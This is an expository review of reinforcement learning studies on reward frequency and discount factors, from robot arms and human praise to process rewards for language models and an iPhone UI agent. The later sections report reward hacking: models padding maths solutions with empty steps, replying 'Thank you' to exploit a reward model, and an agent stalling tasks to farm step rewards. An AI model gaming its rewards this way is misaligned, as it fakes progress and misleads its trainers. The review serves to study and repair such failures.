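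Some of OpenAI Five's behavior could seem impatient. Early in training it favored large fights over building up resources, and even the final version used items and slow-recharging abilities more readily than people do. Berner and colleagues think the rewards probably influenced its style. But the early preference for fights faded while the horizon, the agent's skill and the game were all changing, so the cause of that preference is unclear. As for the items and abilities, using them readily may have been good play, given how often the program won.

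### Robot arms and distance rewards

Dense rewards appear to have done harm in one robotics experiment. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) trained a simulated arm on three tasks: pushing a box to a target, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The agent received −1 at each step while the object was away from the target and 0 once it was there. The paper calls this reward sparse because it is the same everywhere away from the target.

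Their learning algorithm, DDPG, trains one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate the long-run value of those actions. DDPG alone solved none of the three tasks. The researchers then added hindsight experience replay, which stores each attempt a second time as if the object's final position had been the target. A push that missed then counts as a successful push to somewhere else, so the critic has successes to learn from. With this addition, the agent solved all three tasks almost perfectly.

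The next experiment replaced the sparse reward with several rewards based on the distance between the object and the target. Some penalised the remaining distance at every step, and others rewarded the agent for reducing it. With these rewards, the agent solved none of the tasks, with or without hindsight experience replay.

The discount factor was 0.98 for both kinds of reward, which gives a horizon of 50 steps, so a change in discounting can't explain the failure. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two other reasons. One is that the distance reward doesn't match the test of success, which requires only that the object end up close enough to the target.

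A push counted as successful if the box ended within 7 cm of the target. Suppose one policy always leaves the box 8 cm away, while another puts it exactly on target 90% of the time and 30 cm away otherwise. The average squared distance is 64 cm² for the first policy and 90 cm² for the second, so the first would earn more under a reward based on the final squared distance, even though it never succeeds.

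Their other reason is that distance rewards punish an agent for moving the box the wrong way, so they discourage it from experimenting. In some runs, the agent learned not to touch the box at all. Like the agent that followed breadcrumbs into the wrong corner, it stopped exploring before it discovered what a better policy could earn. This resembles short-sightedness, because the agent misses a larger gain later by avoiding a small loss now, but an agent that can't yet control the box may well do worse on average by touching it.

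A distance reward does work in some tasks. Andrychowicz and colleagues also describe a toy task in which the agent flips bits one at a time to match a target string. With the sparse reward, a standard algorithm could solve it for strings of up to 13 bits, or up to 50 with hindsight. They note that a distance reward also solves this task. Every correct flip reduces the distance, so the reward reliably guides the agent to the target.

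In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues extended the comparison to revised versions of the arm tasks and to a simulated hand that turns blocks, eggs and pens, running each combination five times. Agents with hindsight could now learn from distance rewards, but they generally did better with sparse ones. Agents without hindsight usually learned more easily from distance rewards, although they often learned nothing on the hand tasks. The better reward therefore depended on the learning algorithm, which suggests that the rewards differed mainly in how easy they were to learn from.

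Plappert and colleagues' explanation is that the critic only has to distinguish success from failure when the reward is sparse, whereas a distance reward requires it to estimate a complicated function of positions and rotations.

Plappert and colleagues also suggest that a distance reward pushes the agent towards one particular strategy. It may be best to grip an object well before turning it, but the reward encourages the agent to start turning immediately. Among the robot studies, this comes closest to the original worry, since gripping first means giving up early progress for a better result later. But the distance reward penalizes error at every step, so turning immediately could be the best policy for that reward even with no discounting. An experimenter could check by keeping the distance reward, raising γ and seeing whether the agent starts to grip first. Plappert and colleagues don't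 report such a test.

More recent work suggests that the advantage of sparse rewards isn't general. *RoboBallet* (2025), which plans reaching movements for several robots at once, found that hindsight with a sparse reward did about as well as a well-tuned shaped reward, and the researchers chose hindsight because it was simpler. This fits the view that the 2017 distance rewards were badly chosen, though it isn't a replication of the earlier experiments because the robots and tasks are different.

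*Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) supports the point about the critic. When one agent learns many tasks with dense rewards, the rewards differ in size and distribution from task to task, which makes learning harder for the critic. Methods for handling conflicts between tasks helped on a set of arm tasks with dense rewards but made little difference on a parkour task with rewards labelled sparse. But the arm and parkour tasks differ in much more than reward density, and the parkour agent earns its "sparse" reward for keeping up its speed towards the next waypoint, so it can earn the reward without finishing the course.

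### Routes that need planning

In the robot-arm studies, the researchers changed the reward and kept γ fixed. Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, did the opposite. They designed three tasks for a simulated robot that drives around a flat area, with rewards frequent enough for standard algorithms to learn from:

- In PointTSP, the robot has to visit 15 "cities" as quickly as possible within 2,000 steps. Each new city earns 1 point, and visiting them all earns a bonus of 0.01 for every step left.
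- TimedTSP adds a deadline for each city. If the robot misses one, the run ends.
- In ColourMatch, the robot has to make six zones the same colour. Each visit changes a zone to the next of three colours, and the robot gains or loses points according to whether this brings the solution closer.

Without discounting, the points for cities don't distort PointTSP. A robot gets at least 15 points if it visits every city and fewer if it doesn't, so it should put visiting every city ahead of speed. But with γ = 0.99, a point 1,000 steps away is worth only about 0.00004, so the robot has a reason to collect nearby cities first even if that makes the whole route longer.

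The dense rewards create this temptation. If the robot received only the finishing bonus, the fastest route would be best at every γ above 0 among routes whose outcomes are certain, since finishing later means a smaller bonus and a heavier discount. But a robot that starts by moving at random would have little chance of visiting all 15 cities, so it would probably never find the bonus. Li and colleagues didn't train agents on the bonus alone, so their experiment can't show how density affects behaviour at a fixed γ.

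The agents were trained with PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, at discount factors (γ) of 0.99, 0.9975 and 1. Lower discount factors gave better final scores on all three tasks, especially TimedTSP, even though the agents were scored on undiscounted reward.

*Exploring Long-Horizon Reasoning with Deep RL in Combinatorially Hard Tasks*, a poster by Li, Vaezipoor and colleagues on the same tasks, calls this "the paradox of discounting". An agent that discounts neglects long-term effects, but one that doesn't discount learns unstably. The simulated one-legged robot in the reward-tweaking experiments faced the same trade-off.

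The researchers traced the instability to noisy returns, which make PPO's value estimates unreliable. They ran partly trained agents 20 times from the same starting point and measured how much the return varied. At γ = 1, the variance grew steeply with the length of the run, while at 0.99 it stayed fairly low.

To fix this, they had the network predict both the average return and its spread, then made smaller corrections to the value estimate where the predicted spread was wide. With this change, an agent trained at γ = 1 did about as well as ordinary PPO at γ = 0.99 on two tasks and better on TimedTSP. The same change at γ = 0.99 didn't help and sometimes hurt performance, so the improvement on TimedTSP came from combining stable learning with the longer horizon.

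The table gives average scores over 500 runs, both with a discount of 0.99 and with no discount. "Modified PPO" is the version that predicts the spread, and "zone-goals" is a two-level agent.

| Task | Scored at γ | PPO, trained at 0.99 | Modified PPO, trained at 1 | Zone-goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointTSP | 0.99 | 1.13 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PointTSP | 1 | 23.48 | 23.36 | 24.24 |
| TimedTSP | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
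| TimedTSP | 1 | 14.15 | 16.19 | 21.95 |
| ColourMatch | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| ColourMatch | 1 | 16.45 | 16.33 | 18.95 |

On TimedTSP, ordinary PPO had the best discounted score and the worst undiscounted one. It did well on the objective it was trained to maximize, which indicates that its poor undiscounted score came from discounting rather than failed credit assignment. Its routes fit this explanation. In one difficult layout with two cities about to expire, the ordinary agent always drove to the nearest city first, and most of its runs soon ended in failure. The modified agent went straight to the two urgent cities every time.

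The loss in performance was smaller on PointTSP, where ordinary PPO reached the first few cities quickly but often left outlying ones until the end. If every run finished, its average score corresponds to about 1,150 steps, compared with about 1,080 for zone-goals. On ColourMatch, ordinary PPO lost to zone-goals on both scores, so discounting can't be the only reason it did badly there. Li and colleagues think this task requires harder reasoning.

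Zone-goals combines both kinds of training. An upper policy, trained at γ = 1, chooses which zone to visit next. A lower policy, trained at γ = 0.99, steers there and receives a reward at every step for getting closer. The agent can learn steering from frequent rewards with a short horizon because the upper policy chooses the route. The researchers had to specify zones as the units for planning in advance. General-purpose methods designed to discover such units automatically did no better than ordinary PPO.

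### Unrewarded subgoals

Where rewards fall can matter even when they are equally frequent. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) studies tasks in which the agent has to complete a step that earns no reward. In its grid game, several agents have to get past coloured laser beams to reach an exit. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass, but it dies if it walks into a beam of another colour. Agents earn a reward for reaching the exit but not for getting past a laser.

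They first show that reward density, which they define as the share of all possible moves that earn a reward, is a poor measure of difficulty. In a small maze, 3 of 101 possible moves earned a reward. When they disabled up to four unrewarded moves, the density rose from 3.0% to 3.1%, but an agent moving at random reached the exit less often. This result concerns the definition more than learning, since no agent was being trained and the rewards hadn't changed.

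Molinghen and Lenaerts then trained five algorithms on a harder version of the game with four agents and three lasers. Two of the algorithms were designed to find useful subgoals by themselves, yet they did no better than VDN, a simpler method. When the researchers removed the unrewarded steps, both completed the task easily. They seem to need some reward at a subgoal before they can recognise it.

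The most relevant experiment uses a map with two lasers. It uses potential-based shaping to add a shared reward for the first time each agent crosses each laser. The reward arrives 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 steps after the crossing, and 30 sets of agents were trained with VDN for each delay.

Agents learned a good policy much faster with an immediate reward than with no added reward, and shorter delays led to better policies. Reward density was the same for all five delays, so it can't explain the differences between them. This agrees with the result from the game of Catch, where agents had more trouble learning from the same points when they all came at the end.

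This experiment separates the timing of rewards from their number more cleanly than the Dota 2 or robot-arm studies do. If the shaping works as intended, the best policy doesn't change, so the quality of the reward stays fixed too. (When the reward is delayed, this requires a potential that depends on how long ago each agent crossed.) The differences therefore probably come from credit assignment. A prompt reward helps agents learn a step whose benefit comes only later, at the exit, so here the frequent rewards made far-sighted behaviour easier to learn. But the agents never had to choose between a crossing reward and a larger reward elsewhere, and the researchers tested them on the same task they had trained on.

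## Experiments: rewards given or written by people

In the games and robot tasks, a program calculated every reward by a fixed rule. A person can also watch an agent and reward it as it acts, which produces frequent rewards without anyone having to write a formula. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a method for this called TAMER. The trainer presses one key to praise the agent and another to punish it, and the program uses these key presses in three steps:

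1. People take a moment to react, so the program spreads the credit for each key press over the agent's most recent actions. In a fast task, these were the actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.
2. It fits a model that predicts what feedback the trainer would give for any action in any state.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

The third step ignores all later feedback, so TAMER in effect uses γ = 0. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer already considers where an action will lead and praises or punishes it straight away. An agent with γ = 0 can then act well, as it can when V* is the shaping potential.

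Nineteen people trained agents on Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one of them. Over 20 attempts, these agents did better on average than a standard learner that used the game's own reward. The human-trained agents learned to drive away from the goal when necessary, even though they considered only the next key press.

Nine others trained agents to play Tetris. Their agents cleared about 66 lines a game by the third game. No other method in the comparison improved as quickly, though some cleared hundreds of thousands of lines a game after thousands of games.

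### Praise that keeps an agent from finishing

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2015) asked what happens when an agent also values the praise it expects later. They noticed that earlier projects with human trainers all discounted heavily. Most used a discount factor (γ) between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas designers who program the reward themselves rarely go below 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only 13% of its value.

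People also praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone checked the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents and found that 45 gave more positive reward than negative, while the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more praise than punishment.

Such praise can create the same trap as the bonus in the corridor, because a loop of actions may earn more praise than punishment. Knox and Stone call such a loop a "positive circuit".

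They first tested this with the reward models that 19 trainers had produced on Mountain Car. They froze each model and trained new agents on it at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. At γ = 1, none of the 19 agents ended up reaching the hilltop within the time limit, and at 0.99 only one did. Yet every agent collected more predicted praise per run at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, as one would expect from reward farming. However, the trainers had been teaching agents with γ = 0 and might have given a far-sighted agent different feedback.

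A second experiment removed that problem by having people train agents live at different discount factors (γ). Online workers taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 steps. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, with 7 to 10 for each γ (0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1). The agent updated its plan about 40 times per step, using its latest model of the trainer's feedback. It therefore followed its objective closely, so failed credit assignment is unlikely to explain the results.

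Agents did worse as γ rose. Those with γ = 0 were more likely to reach the water the full five times than those with γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) or γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference between 0 and 0.7 wasn't statistically significant. For 35 of the 42 trainers, the learned rewards contained at least one positive circuit, so an agent with γ = 1 would have done best never to finish. (Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, give a lower share for the earlier experiment, two-thirds.)

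The sign of the rewards caused more of the trouble than their frequency. All the trainers of agents with γ = 0 gave more praise than punishment, while most trainers at γ = 0.99 and above did the opposite. Within each group, the agents that never reached the water had received the highest ratios of praise to punishment. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Constant punishment is just as frequent as constant praise, but it gives a far-sighted agent a reason to finish quickly. It is risky if a run can also end in failure, because the agent may then fail quickly to end the punishment.

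### Letting the praise continue after the goal

Knox and Stone then had the agent treat the robot's return to the start, after it reached the water, as one more step in an endless task. The agent's plans therefore included the praise it would receive on the next trip.

For example, suppose a trainer gives 1 point for each step forward along the route and nothing for a step back, and the agent is one step from the goal. The table compares finishing with stepping back and forth forever.

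| γ | Finish, and the task ends | Step back and forth | Finish, and start again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 49.7 | 100 |

When the task ends at the goal, looping is better once γ exceeds about 0.62. When the agent can start again, finishing is better at every γ, because the agent earns praise on every step of the route but only half the steps of the loop.

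In the continuing version of the maze, which used 107 trainers, agents had similar success rates at every γ below 1. Agents with γ = 0.99 fully succeeded most often, but the difference from other values below 1 was not statistically significant. More praise was no longer associated with worse performance.

The far-sighted agents also adapted better to changes. Knox and Stone blocked the shortest route near its end for agents that had learned to reach the water reliably. Nine of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at 0.7 or 0. In a separate test, 18 of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 reached the water from all ten squares off the usual route. Some agents may have visited more of those squares in training, so γ may not account for the whole difference.

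These tests come closer than most to measuring how an agent behaves in a new situation. Every agent had learned from frequent feedback, and those with a long horizon were the most likely to have learned where the goal was as well as which steps to take. But no agents were trained on rare rewards, so the experiment can't show how frequent feedback itself affects behavior in a new situation.

Making the task continuous helped much less when the agent planned imperfectly. In larger tasks, an agent can't update its estimate for every state at every step, so it mostly updates states near its current position. Knox and Stone tested such an agent in the same maze at γ = 0.99. The median agent took 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for the agent that updated every state. They suspect that praise caused this too. All values start at zero, so a few rounds of praise make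 familiar squares look better than unvisited ones, and the agent stays near home even though the objective now favours the goal.

They also added a pit that sent the robot back to the start. In the version where runs ended, the agent with the imperfect planner reached the goal ten times more often than the one with the better planner (p = 0.04), perhaps because it was worse at finding the positive circuits.

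### Why designers chose short horizons

In these projects, the agents trained with frequent human feedback were short-sighted because the designers set a low γ. When people often praised agents with a high γ, the agents remained far-sighted and gave future praise so much weight that they avoided the goal.

Knox and Stone's experiments justify the designers' choice of a short horizon, since it worked better with the feedback people gave. The experiments are weaker evidence about why the designers chose it. In their 2013 paper, Knox and Stone offer the link with positive feedback as a hypothesis about earlier projects, and in 2009 they argued for TAMER on the grounds that a trainer's feedback already takes the future into account. They recommend using a short horizon for present applications and studying long horizons in continuing tasks.

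### Feedback as a comparison

TAMER assumes that people's feedback for an action doesn't depend on how the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested that assumption by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two runs, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the worker's group. In the third run, every dog took the same passable route, and the researchers compared the groups' feedback for its first step, given on a scale from −50 to 50.

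| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Passable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step earned praise from most people who had seen the dog do worse, and criticism from most of the others. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's current policy:

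A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the action's Q-value and V(s) is the state's value, both under the current policy. As an agent adopts a good action, the action's advantage falls to zero, which would explain why trainers praise less as training goes on.

This gives a different reason to ignore later feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) points out that the advantages of all later actions average zero if the agent keeps to its current policy. Adding them to the first piece of feedback, which already includes the action's long-run effect, therefore introduces noise without changing the average.

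If trainers always compared the agent with one fixed policy, it could sum their advantage feedback at the same γ and still find the best behaviour. This works because an advantage equals, on average, r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the task's reward plus a potential-based shaping term. But a trainer's standard rises as the agent improves. A stored reward model can keep rewarding an action that trainers praised when it was an improvement, even after the agent has learned something better. Feedback based on different standards also no longer cancels around a loop, so repeating the loop can produce a net positive reward.

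The strict version of this theory doesn't fit all the evidence. A dog that repeats its usual passable step has an advantage of zero, yet people scored that step well below zero. The theory also doesn't easily explain the Tetris trainers who mostly praised agents that could barely play. People may combine comparison with a general habit of praising.

MacGlashan and colleagues built the comparison into an algorithm called COACH, which makes an action more likely after praise and less likely after punishment, without predicting any later feedback. A trainer can also give a stronger reward that reinforces a long series of earlier actions. With COACH, a wheeled robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned only three and tended to forget what it had learned earlier.

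In one test, the trainer had taught the TAMER robot to stay still by praising it many times in quick succession. A single further press of the praise key then made it start moving, because that press lowered the model's estimate of the value of staying still. The trainer was one of the researchers, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the study with the dog.

### How experts write rewards

People who write a reward function in advance might be expected to think about how rewards add up, especially if they know reinforcement learning. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people who knew reinforcement learning write reward functions. The participants were a postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, 5 master's students and 7 advanced undergraduates, some of whom may have qualified for the study by passing a course.

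Each participant had an hour to train an agent for a small grid game that lasts 200 steps. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent scores a point for each step on which it isn't hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings. Every algorithm on offer could learn from the score alone, but 97% of participants added dense rewards anyway.

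Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each participant's rewards and chosen γ. This policy performed as well as the intended one for 83% of participants when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 47% when food and water were in opposite corners. The other 53% had therefore written rewards that failed in at least one layout.

One participant ranked the four states sensibly, assigning 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 to being both. Under these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking. The agent collects a small reward at every step there, while a trip to the food risks the −1 for being hungry and thirsty.

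As they worked, 83% of participants described rating states one at a time in this way. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that the agent might visit some states more often than others. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the faulty rewards. Their test used each participant's own γ, so a failure could come from a bad set of rewards or a bad choice of horizon. The study also covers only one simple game.

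They also trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for this game, at discount factors (γ) of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.99. How well a reward function did at one γ hardly predicted how well it did at another, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. One function gave a reward of 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it averaged roughly 87,000 to 102,000 points over training at γ = 0.8, compared with 5,000 to 20,000 at γ = 0.99. These scores include the agents' early mistakes, so the gap may come from slower learning at the longer horizon rather than a different best policy.

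Setting γ to 0, as TAMER does, wouldn't fix the experts' rewards. A TAMER trainer can praise a step towards the food, but the experts could base rewards only on hunger and thirst. An agent with γ = 0 that was away from both corners would therefore have no reason to prefer one direction to another. It needs a longer horizon to find the food, and with that horizon it can also discover that staying at the water yields more reward.

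## Experiments: language models rewarded at each step

The experts who wrote rewards for the food-and-water game rated each state separately and mostly ignored how the ratings would add up. Developers of language models can make the same mistake when they score an answer step by step.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model is the policy and the tokens are its actions. An outcome reward scores only the final result, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A step reward, also called a process reward, scores each step of the solution. People can't check every step during training, so a second model, called a process reward model, usually scores them.

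Developers can train this second model on steps that people have labelled, or they can generate the labels automatically. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, generated them automatically. They had a language model write eight continuations from the end of each step, and they labelled the step correct if any of the eight reached the right answer. Such a label shows only whether the solution can still succeed, so even a step that adds nothing can be labelled correct.

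Process reward models are good at picking out right answers. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used their own model to choose among 1,024 answers to each problem in MATH, a set of competition maths problems. It chose a right answer 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. But choosing among finished answers is an easier test than training, which pushes a model towards whatever earns the highest score, including answers that nobody would normally write.

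### Why a sum pays for extra steps

Gao and colleagues trained small models with PPO on a total that, leaving out a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, was

total = sum of the step scores + 5 if the final answer is correct

The step scores lie between 0 and 1, so no step can lower the total. In one solution, the first five steps were sensible and scored between 0.93 and 0.98. The model then wrote steps such as "Step ready" and "Step nothing", which scored 0.12 to 0.20 each, and finished with a total of 146.42. At those scores, 25 to 42 empty steps earn as much as a right answer.

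This is reward farming, and as in the corridor, a longer horizon makes it more attractive. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists meaningless repetition as a common form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. The first, clipping, subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, a step scoring 0.98 earns 0 and an empty step scoring 0.2 earns −0.6, so padding cannot raise the total.

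The second repair rewards each step with the difference between its own score and the score of the next step:

reward for step k = score of step k − score of step k+1

The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets none because the reward for a right answer already covers that step. When the training algorithm adds up the rewards from step k onwards, the later scores cancel, leaving the score of step k plus the reward for a right answer. The model therefore learns as if γ were 0 for step scores and 1 for the final answer.

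The table shows how a model with 1.5 billion parameters did on MATH.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Right answer only | 30.6% |
| Right answer + step scores | 11.2% |
| Right answer + clipped scores | 30.3% |
| Right answer + score differences | 30.7% |
| Right answer + both repairs | 31.4% |

The figure for plain step scores comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy fell sharply in later passes. The two repairs prevented this drop, but even together they raised accuracy by less than a percentage point over training without step scores. Across six models of up to 7 billion parameters, using both repairs usually improved results further than rewarding right answers alone did.

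A fixed penalty for each step was a less reliable remedy. Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions with repeated steps and found that, with enough repetition, the padded solution still scored higher than the original. This happens whenever an empty step earns more reward than the penalty subtracts.

### Crediting the worst step

Cheng and colleagues (a different Cheng from the one behind heuristic-guided learning) attribute the problem to summing the step scores. Developers who use a process reward model to choose among finished answers usually judge each answer by its lowest-scoring step, since one mistake can ruin a solution. Cheng and colleagues use the same rule in training. Each step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that step's score as its return, and later steps get 0.

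Suppose a model writes two planning steps, makes a calculation mistake and then draws a wrong conclusion. The scores here are invented, and the returns leave out discounting and the comparison with other attempts.

| Step | Score | Return when scores add up | Return from the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| More planning | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
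| Wrong conclusion | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

When the step rewards are summed, the first planning step gets a positive return even though the solution fails, and the attempt to calculate gets the lowest return. A model that planned and then stopped would get 1.7, and it would get more by planning more. Cheng and colleagues saw this in training, where the model learned to write out its thinking without solving the problem.

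Crediting the worst step removes the reward for padding. But in this example, stopping after the two planning steps would still earn 0.8, compared with −0.7 for the full attempt. The rule gives the model no reason to continue, because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in two ways, scoring every step in both, so the rewards were equally frequent. With summed scores, training collapsed at the 25th update, and by the 80th the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. With credit based on the worst step, it averaged 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% of a model rewarded only for right answers, and it needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks.

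At around the 270th update, though, the model with worst-step credit also began to exploit the scores. It wrote replies such as "Thank you" or nothing, and the process reward model scored them highly because it judges each step without information about whether anything will follow. The underlying weakness was in the scores, although summing them made the failure come much sooner.

Cheng and colleagues prevented this by also rewarding right answers on a tenth of the problems, which raised the average to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, all three versions averaged between 45% and 46%.

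### A phone agent that took too long

An agent that uses apps has to take real actions to collect its step rewards, whereas an empty step in mathematics is just more text. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (Duan, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2026) describes an Apple project that trained an 8-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks on virtual iPhones, such as finding a pair of shoes and adding it to a shopping basket. The model looks at the screen and decides what to do next, and a second model works out where to tap. Each task is limited to 30 steps.

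Two other language models act as judges. One compares the screen before and after each step and decides whether the step made progress. The other decides at the end whether the agent completed the task.

In an early run, the agent earned 1 point for each approved step, 10 for completing the task, and 5 if something outside its control, such as a paywall, prevented completion. There were no negative rewards or discounting. Duan and colleagues report that the agent learned to draw tasks out, collecting step rewards instead of finishing.

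They then changed the reward. An approved step still earns 1 and a failed one 0, but the agent loses 2 for carrying on after it has completed the task. At the end, it earns 2 for completing the task and saying so, loses 0.75 for running out of steps and loses 1 for falsely claiming success. The return from step t is

final reward + r_t + ½r_{t+1} + ¼r_{t+2} + …

where r is the step reward. Step rewards therefore have a γ of ½ and a horizon of two steps, while the final reward keeps its full value however far away it is.

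The table applies the published reward values to three invented plans and assumes that the judge approves every step. Its figures are calculations, not results from the study.

| Plan | Early reward, γ = 1 | New reward values, γ = 1 | New reward values, γ = ½ for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at step 8 | 18 | 10 | 3.99 |
| Take 30 steps, never finish | 30 | 29.25 | 1.25 |
| Take 30 steps, finish on the last | 40 | 32 | 4.00 |

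With the early reward, an agent scores higher by never finishing than by finishing at step 8. The new values alone don't change that, because a penalty of 0.75 is small compared with 22 extra points for steps. Discounting the step rewards makes finishing at step 8 clearly better. Here a shorter horizon makes the agent more likely to reach the distant goal, as it did for the agents that human praise had kept from their goal.

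The agent still has some reason to delay. If it can finish at its next step, finishing is worth 3. Taking many more approved steps and then finishing is worth almost 4, because waiting doesn't shrink the final reward. The judge is supposed to prevent this by not approving wasted steps. One wasted step that earns 0 lowers the value of finishing from 3 to 2.5, whereas with no discount the value would stay at 3.

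Duan and colleagues left the final reward undiscounted because at γ = ½ it would hardly affect the early steps. On a 20-step task, a final reward of 2 would be worth about four millionths of a point at the first step. The agent would have little reason to take a longer route that reached the goal if the step judge scored it poorly. They also say that a short horizon for step rewards makes the return easier for the critic to predict.

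In the main text, Duan and colleagues attribute the early failure to the lack of discounting, but their appendix shows that several things changed between the early and later runs. The early run used GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that scored above average. The later runs used PPO with a critic. They also stress in the appendix that the early reward never punished a wrong action. They don't report how long the early agent's attempts became, or any results from changing only γ.

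GRPO adds up all the rewards from an attempt before comparing it with other attempts, so a single reward of the same total at the end would have taught the agent the same thing. The early agent had a reason to stall because its total grew with the number of steps, not because the rewards came early.

### Step rewards against a final reward alone

Duan and colleagues also trained an agent with PPO on the final reward alone. This tests step rewards better than the early run did because the algorithm stays the same. The table shows the share of tasks completed on three benchmarks. UINavBench uses real iPhone apps, iOSWorld uses iPhone apps built for testing, and AndroidWorld uses real Android apps.

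| Training | UINavBench | iOSWorld | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.7% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| Final reward only, 168 updates | 17.6% | 5.3% | 6.9% |
| Final reward only, 336 updates | 21.6% | 7.5% | 19.8% |
| Step and final rewards, 168 updates | 25.5% | 6.0% | 20.7% |
| Step and final rewards, 336 updates | 32.4% | 2.3% | 32.8% |

After 336 updates, the agent with step rewards did much better than the final-only agent on UINavBench and AndroidWorld but worse on iOSWorld. Duan and colleagues write that even with half as many updates, it matched or beat the final-only agent "across benchmarks". That isn't true on iOSWorld, where it scored 6.0% after 168 updates and the final-only agent scored 7.5% after 336.

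iOSWorld has 133 tasks, and the final scores correspond to 3 completed by the agent with step rewards and 10 by the final-only agent. These numbers are too small to show that step rewards did harm. Duan and colleagues say that later versions of their agents sometimes confused a test app with a real one of the same name and tried to install it from the App Store. That may explain low scores in general, but the final-only agent improved over the same period. A variant with the same step rewards and a different critic scored 9.8%, the best result on iOSWorld among the agents they trained, so step rewards alone probably didn't cause the low score.

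The AndroidWorld result is relevant to how agents behave in new situations, because the agents did all their reinforcement learning on iPhones, although their earlier imitation training included recordings from Android phones. One task was to delete three recipes from a long list. The agent with step rewards searched for each recipe by name, while the final-only agent scrolled through the list and ran out of steps. An agent with a general habit of drawing tasks out would have scrolled. However, none of the three benchmarks was designed to offer a choice between a small early payoff and a larger later one.

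The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reward frequency, because the step judge gives the agent information about which actions made progress that the final-only agent never receives. Step rewards also require a call to the judge at every step, so equal numbers of updates don't mean equal compute, as Singh and colleagues found in mathematics.

### A graded score at the end

The travel-planning study, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, also compares "dense" and "sparse" rewards, but it pays all of them once, after the agent has submitted its plan. The agent looks up flights, hotels and restaurants, and then writes an itinerary that has to respect common sense and the customer's requirements, such as a budget. The study compares four rewards:

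- The "dense" reward adds up five scores: the share of common-sense checks passed, the share of customer requirements met, a point for passing all of the first kind, a point for passing all of the second, and a point for passing everything.
- The "semi-sparse" reward keeps only the three all-or-nothing points.
- The sparse reward is 1 for a plan that passes everything and 0 for any other.
- The staged reward starts as the dense one and changes to the sparse one during training.

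GRPO also gives every action in an attempt the same credit, so the study tests grading, not frequency.

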